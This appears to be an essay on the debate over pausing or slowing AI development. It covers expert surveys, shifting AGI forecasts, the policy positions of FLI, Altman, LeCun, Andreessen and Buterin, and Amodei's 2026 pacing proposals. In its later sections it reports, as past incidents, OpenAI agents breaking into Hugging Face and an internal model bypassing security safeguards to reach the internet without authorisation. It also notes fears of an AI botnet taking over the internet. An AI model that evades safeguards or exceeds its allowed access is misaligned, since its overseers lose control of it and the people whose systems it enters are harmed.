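Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would be enough, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to try to preserve itself and wanted more caution. Andreessen and LeCun would fit the first group reasonably well, and Bengio the second. Verdon fits neither, because he was willing to think of a neural network as alive but still wanted to speed up AI development.

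Field suggests that sceptics often do not know the arguments. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

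The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to learn the vocabulary. Giving participants a text to read should have helped to separate cause from effect, but it hardly changed anyone's mind, whether they read Russell's warning or an ordinary news story. Only 87 people remained by then, divided among four texts, so the groups were too small to detect a modest effect. LeCun also doesn't fit the explanation well, since he argued with Russell about the coffee robot in 2019 and was not persuaded.

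Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. All nine of the safety researchers' average scores are exact sevenths, which suggests there were only seven of them. Still, the difference between the groups matches the public dispute. On the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, safety researchers averaged 1.86 out of 5, while academics averaged 3.18.

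### How the forecasts have fared

The people who thought AGI might be near have mostly moved their dates closer. Tegmark told TIME in 2023 that AI's power had grown "even faster than I expected". By 2025 Hinton was naming 2028 to 2030, and Musk 2029, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* Bengio shortened his estimate sharply in 2023 but has not brought it forward since. In January 2026 he described possibilities ranging from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology meets unexpected limits (Business Today, *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?*, 2026), so the near end of his range has moved from 2028 to about 2031. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in two to three years, down from his earlier estimate of three to five, according to Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*.

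Ng and LeCun have changed their views much less. Tegmark recalled that in 2016 Ng had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ten years later Ng was still calling the warnings science fiction. His caution is understandable, since he admitted during the April 2023 discussion that he had once been too optimistic about self-driving cars. LeCun said in late November 2026 that systems trained only on text would never reach human-level intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

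In Seoul in October, LeCun conceded that AI does well at mathematics and programming. People use both to build AI, so these are the skills that Good's argument needs. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he added that AI develops gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman machine could suddenly appear and rule humanity. He may be right, but gradual progress can still be too fast for people to supervise.

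Experts as a group have underestimated how fast AI would improve at software. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. METR, which tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they would take a human expert and reports the longest that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the best model would manage 3.4-hour tasks by the end of the year. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, but on 8 May, before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

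Yet the same experts expected AGI in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2039. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Both groups answered on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80 per cent likely. Under their demanding definition, an AI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone can accept that AI has improved at software faster than the panel expected and still doubt that it will soon do the work of lawyers, nurse managers and sales directors.

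*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and the top AI companies, who still disagreed about the risks and the timing. Ng's forecast has not failed, since 30 years from 2023 is 2053 and the median expert's date is 2050. But his confidence that any escape from human control was at least decades away looks harder to justify now that AI is improving at software faster than experts expected.

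### Six months out of how long?

Ng's doubt that six months could matter depended on his forecast of when AGI would arrive. If AGI is *T* years away, a six-month pause is 0.5 ÷ *T* of the time left to prepare for it. Times in the table start from March 2023.

| Forecast | Years to AGI | Six months as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Ng's longer guess | 50 | 1% |
| Ng's shorter guess | 30 | 1.7% |
| Median expert on the 2026 panel | 27 | 1.9% |
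| Median researcher surveyed in 2023 | 24 | 2.1% |
| The far end of Bengio's 2023 range | 20 | 2.5% |
| AGI in ten years | 10 | 5% |
| Hassabis's forecast of October 2026 | about 6 | 8% |
| The near end of Bengio's 2023 range | 5 | 10% |
| AGI in three years | 3 | 17% |

Ng was right given his own assumptions, and nearly right given those of most researchers. If Hassabis's forecast was correct, the pause would have provided eight times as much preparation as Ng thought. The three-year forecast has already failed by the panel's standard, because the panel's experts did not think in spring 2026 that AGI existed.

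The objection also gets weaker if Ng was only fairly sure of his forecast. Suppose someone in 2023 was 90 per cent confident that AGI was 50 years away but allowed a 10 per cent chance that it was three. A six-month pause would then take up an average of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 17%, or 2.6 per cent, of the remaining time, more than twice Ng's figure. Most of that comes from the unlikely three-year case. Anyone unsure of the date should therefore give short forecasts more weight than their probability alone suggests, which is close to what Szilard recommended.

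These percentages count every month of preparation equally, but some months are probably worth more than others. Safety researchers can learn more from a system that nearly matches people than from GPT-4, so someone who expected AGI in six years might have preferred to pause in the fifth year. This objection is better than Ng's because it does not depend on AGI being far away. It applies less to laws and inspectors, because governments need years to put them in place and a shorter forecast leaves less time to start.

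## What each side wanted done, in 2023 and in 2025–2026

The people in this dispute are easier to group by their demands than by their forecasts, which do not divide them into two camps. But grouping them by demands does not separate those who signed the pause letter from those who refused. The table compares what the main figures asked for in 2023.

| | Stop large training runs | Licences and audits | Rules on products | Safety research | Who decides |
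|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Yes, for at least six months | Both | Liability, watermarks | More public money | Governments, if laboratories won't |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, indefinitely | A shrinking cap on computation | None in his TIME article | Perhaps 30 years of it first | States, by treaty |
| Altman | No | Both, for the most capable models | Lighter for small companies | A fifth of OpenAI's computing power | A federal agency |
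| Gebru, Bender and colleagues | Not their priority | Disclosure of training data | Labels on synthetic media | Systems with defined purposes | Public regulators |
| LeCun and Ng | No | Ng favoured audits | Yes | Ng wanted more | Product regulators |
| Andreessen | No | No | Existing laws only | AI for defence | Companies and markets |
| Verdon | No | Audits, if customers want them | Liability, labels for bots | No fixed share of spending | Companies and markets |

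Only FLI and Yudkowsky wanted to stop training. FLI also wanted permanent rules, which had wider support. Altman asked the Senate for licences and independent audits. Ng called the moratorium a terrible idea, but said in the same tweets that rules on transparency and auditing would do more for safety. Only Andreessen wanted no new outside checks.

FLI also moved towards its critics. In September 2023, it asked governments to register large collections of computing power, audit powerful systems, and license their deployment only after the developer had proved them safe (Future of Life Institute, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI*, 2023). LeCun's models for product regulation were drugs, cars and aeroplanes, and a drug company has to prove its product safe before selling it, so he could hardly object to the principle of the licence, though he might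 have objected to the standard of proof. But Aguirre said that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now," and FLI also wanted governments to be able to halt development before there was a product.

The positions differ most in the last column. FLI, Altman and Yudkowsky wanted governments to have the final say over the most powerful models, whereas Andreessen and Verdon trusted competition more than any official. The accelerationists made fewer specific proposals of their own. The New Atlantis quoted an anonymous supporter whose advice on families, startups, spaceships and energy policy was "just build".

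### Buterin's third programme

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin answered Andreessen's manifesto with a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). The essay set out d/acc, the position he later defended against Verdon. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential development, which means choosing which technologies to speed up.

Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines, early detection of new diseases and secure software. He has argued that good defensive technology gives everyone something closer to the protection of mountains and rivers. In his account, an island that lives by sea trade can be open and free, while people on the open steppe must conquer or be conquered.

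Vitalik Buterin shared Verdon's fear of concentrated power but thought e/acc would bring it about. According to Unchained, he argued that many markets are natural monopolies, so a free market in AI would probably end with one company in control. The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's essay combined ideas people often think conflict, and was not simply a case for stopping, slowing down or going faster.

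Most people in the table could have supported the defensive list. Andreessen had already asked governments to work with companies on using AI for defence, and nothing in FLI's proposed pause would have delayed a vaccine. General-purpose AI is harder to agree on, because a model that finds the flaws in a program is equally useful to the program's owner and to an attacker. Buterin's faith that new technology repairs the damage done by old technology also rested on cases such as smog, acid rain and the ozone hole, which gave people years to notice and respond.

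He knew that AI might not give them those years, and wrote that it called for unusual care. In January 2025 he proposed starting with legal liability. If that was not enough, he wanted controls built into industrial-scale AI hardware, so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Although his position was supposed to be a compromise, this was far more drastic than FLI's request that nobody train anything more powerful than GPT-4.

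### From a pause to a ban

FLI's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again. Hinton, who had refused in 2023, also signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

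Unlike the 2023 pause, the new demand had no end date. But it concerned a machine nobody had built, so no company would have had to cancel anything immediately, whereas the earlier pause would have stopped Google's Gemini training run. LeCun had said in 2023 that people would simply not build an AI if they realised it was not safe. FLI was now asking governments to make that a legal requirement.

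The American Enterprise Institute made the China objection. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, complained that the statement was too vague for anyone to turn into policy. He had a point, since a regulator would need to know when a training run starts to count as developing superintelligence, and FLI did not specify this. The first condition is also a problem, because scientists may find it hard to agree that a superintelligent machine is controllable when nobody is allowed to build one. They could learn a good deal from weaker systems, but a sceptic could always reply that a superintelligent one would behave differently. The ban might then last for ever, which some of the signatories would not mind.

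The most important change from 2023 was requiring public support, which turned a complaint about who makes such decisions into a rule about who has to consent.

### Amodei's six weeks

By autumn 2026, some of the people FLI had asked to pause were calling for a slowdown themselves. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pausing had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so he compared studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

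He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's argument about 2023 is good for laboratory research but weaker against the rest of FLI's plan, because people can write an auditing standard or set up a regulator without a dangerous model to study. The first step of his own proposal is an example. It would place outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access an employee has, to check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei calls this the key to verifying any slowdown, and he borrowed it from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Companies could have begun working out the details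 in 2023. His other steps are common limits for companies in democratic countries, with government help, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states.

On 30 November Amodei went further, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says the delay is meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that no incident prompted it. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. By the letter's definition, though, Anthropic was pausing, because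 it had held back a system more powerful than its existing ones while its products stayed on sale. It was doing so alone and for about a quarter of the time the letter asked for.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run starts with better methods.

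Lifland was more impressed by another of Amodei's measures, a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The wait applies to each new, better model, so the delays accumulate. These are Lifland's median estimates, on the generous assumption that companies always follow the rule.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
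|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

At the same proportion, FLI's six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed dangerous AI by 9 to 13 days. The true delay would probably have been longer, because labs then relied more on scale, had little help from AI in their research, and would all have paused together. Still, a training pause can lose much of its effect if research continues, which FLI expressly allowed.

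Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. A company that stops alone may give up much of its lead while barely delaying the date when someone builds something dangerous. Company heads made the same argument in 2023, but without numbers. A pause may still be worthwhile, for example if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, which would help even if dangerous AI arrived no later.

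### Who welcomed the slowdown

Rival companies were more receptive to a slowdown than in 2023. Musk and Altman both backed the September proposal within days (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits, adjustable over time, on how far AI's intelligence should exceed ours (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had itself delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In 2023 Altman defended a company's right to train first and spend months on safety afterwards, but he has since accepted that some of the waiting has to come before training.

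Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, took the other side at a San Francisco conference in September. "Run as fast as you can," he said, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Investors hostile to Amodei had made up their minds before the delay, and David Sacks was mocking Amodei's "DMV for AI" in August.

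LeCun had too. In an interview published on 1 October, he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that Amodei's and Altman's warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Yet he blamed that summer's incidents on laboratories that don't understand cybersecurity, and improving security was one of Amodei's two main reasons for the delay.

Venkatesh Rao, a writer sympathetic to acceleration, published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) under the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapted from a soldiers' saying about moving quickly without making mistakes. This view is compatible with everything Verdon hopes for if a serious accident would set AI back further than the delay does.

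The sharpest criticism came from people who wanted more. Lifland thought that making the risk "very small", as Amodei hoped, would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He wanted AI research and development paused as soon as possible to buy time and show Beijing that Washington was serious. If China was clearly going to race anyway, he would resume, as slowly as America could without losing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed Amodei's insistence that federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. But he thought that by racing to be the best example, Anthropic also drew its rivals into racing.

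Dave Karpf did not want Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, setting the speed of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. FLI had also objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions. A voluntary six-week delay does not address this objection, since Amodei can end the delay at any time.

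### The president the accelerationists chose

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024. According to Fortune (2024), they said Biden's regulators threatened to crush startups, which they called "Little Tech", and Horowitz thought the future of America was at stake. After the election, Nadia Asparouhova told Marketplace that the e/acc label had probably already peaked, because the confidence it stood for had spread through the whole industry.

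In 2025 404 Media argued that the accelerationists had elected a decel and "methodically blown off" their own toes. Its complaint, as summarised by Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, was about tariffs and a brain drain, which can slow a technology industry but are not limits on AI. On AI, the administration was doing much of what its backers had asked. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026), described two years in which the administration rolled back regulation and embraced the technology's rapid expansion.

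The insult became more accurate in 2026. That June, the government made Anthropic turn off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). Techdirt called this a worse version of what Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of doing. By August, the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026).

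However, the administration's statements do not support calling Trump a decelerationist. In September he rejected the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk had just requested. About five weeks before the November elections, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and others went to the White House to sign on to the president's "Super Intelligence" agenda, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026). Amodei wrote that the White House's accord on the subject recommended something like his embedded evaluators. Trump's government therefore wants AI built quickly and also wants to decide which models the public may use. Andreessen, who warned in 2023 about officials choosing which AI companies could operate, ought to find the second aim alarming, because it is roughly the licensing he opposed, without a statute to limit it.

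### One ideology or two?

The best case for saying that accelerationists and people who want to slow AI down share one ideology is that someone can move from the first group to the second just by changing their estimate of the danger. In January 2026 Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk almost as a religion, and complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that accelerationists and safety advocates had both failed to offer people an inspiring future. By September he wanted to slow frontier AI development because his estimate of the danger had risen, though he still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Yudkowsky changed his mind in the same way two decades earlier and went much further.

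If everyone accepted the same estimate of the danger, some of them would agree on what to do. Hinton already shared Bengio's fears in 2023, and by 2025 both had signed FLI's statement. Altman and FLI already agreed about the danger but disagreed over timing and tactics, and Altman has moved towards limits on capability.

Verdon could probably hold his position even if he thought catastrophe more likely, because his case against central control does not depend on its probability. If he came to believe the risk was 10 per cent, he could consistently ask for more laboratories and stricter liability while still opposing a government-enforced cap on training.

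Buterin comes closest to showing how views on risk and on power each shape a position, because he takes the risk seriously and distrusts central power about as much as Verdon does. The danger persuaded him that there must be a way to slow AI down, and his distrust of power determined who should control it. Under his design, chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, which would have to approve all of them or none, so no single government could control the system. FLI and the company heads who now want to slow down share one outlook and have argued about when to act on it. They disagree with Verdon about who has the right to tell anyone to stop, which no forecast will settle.
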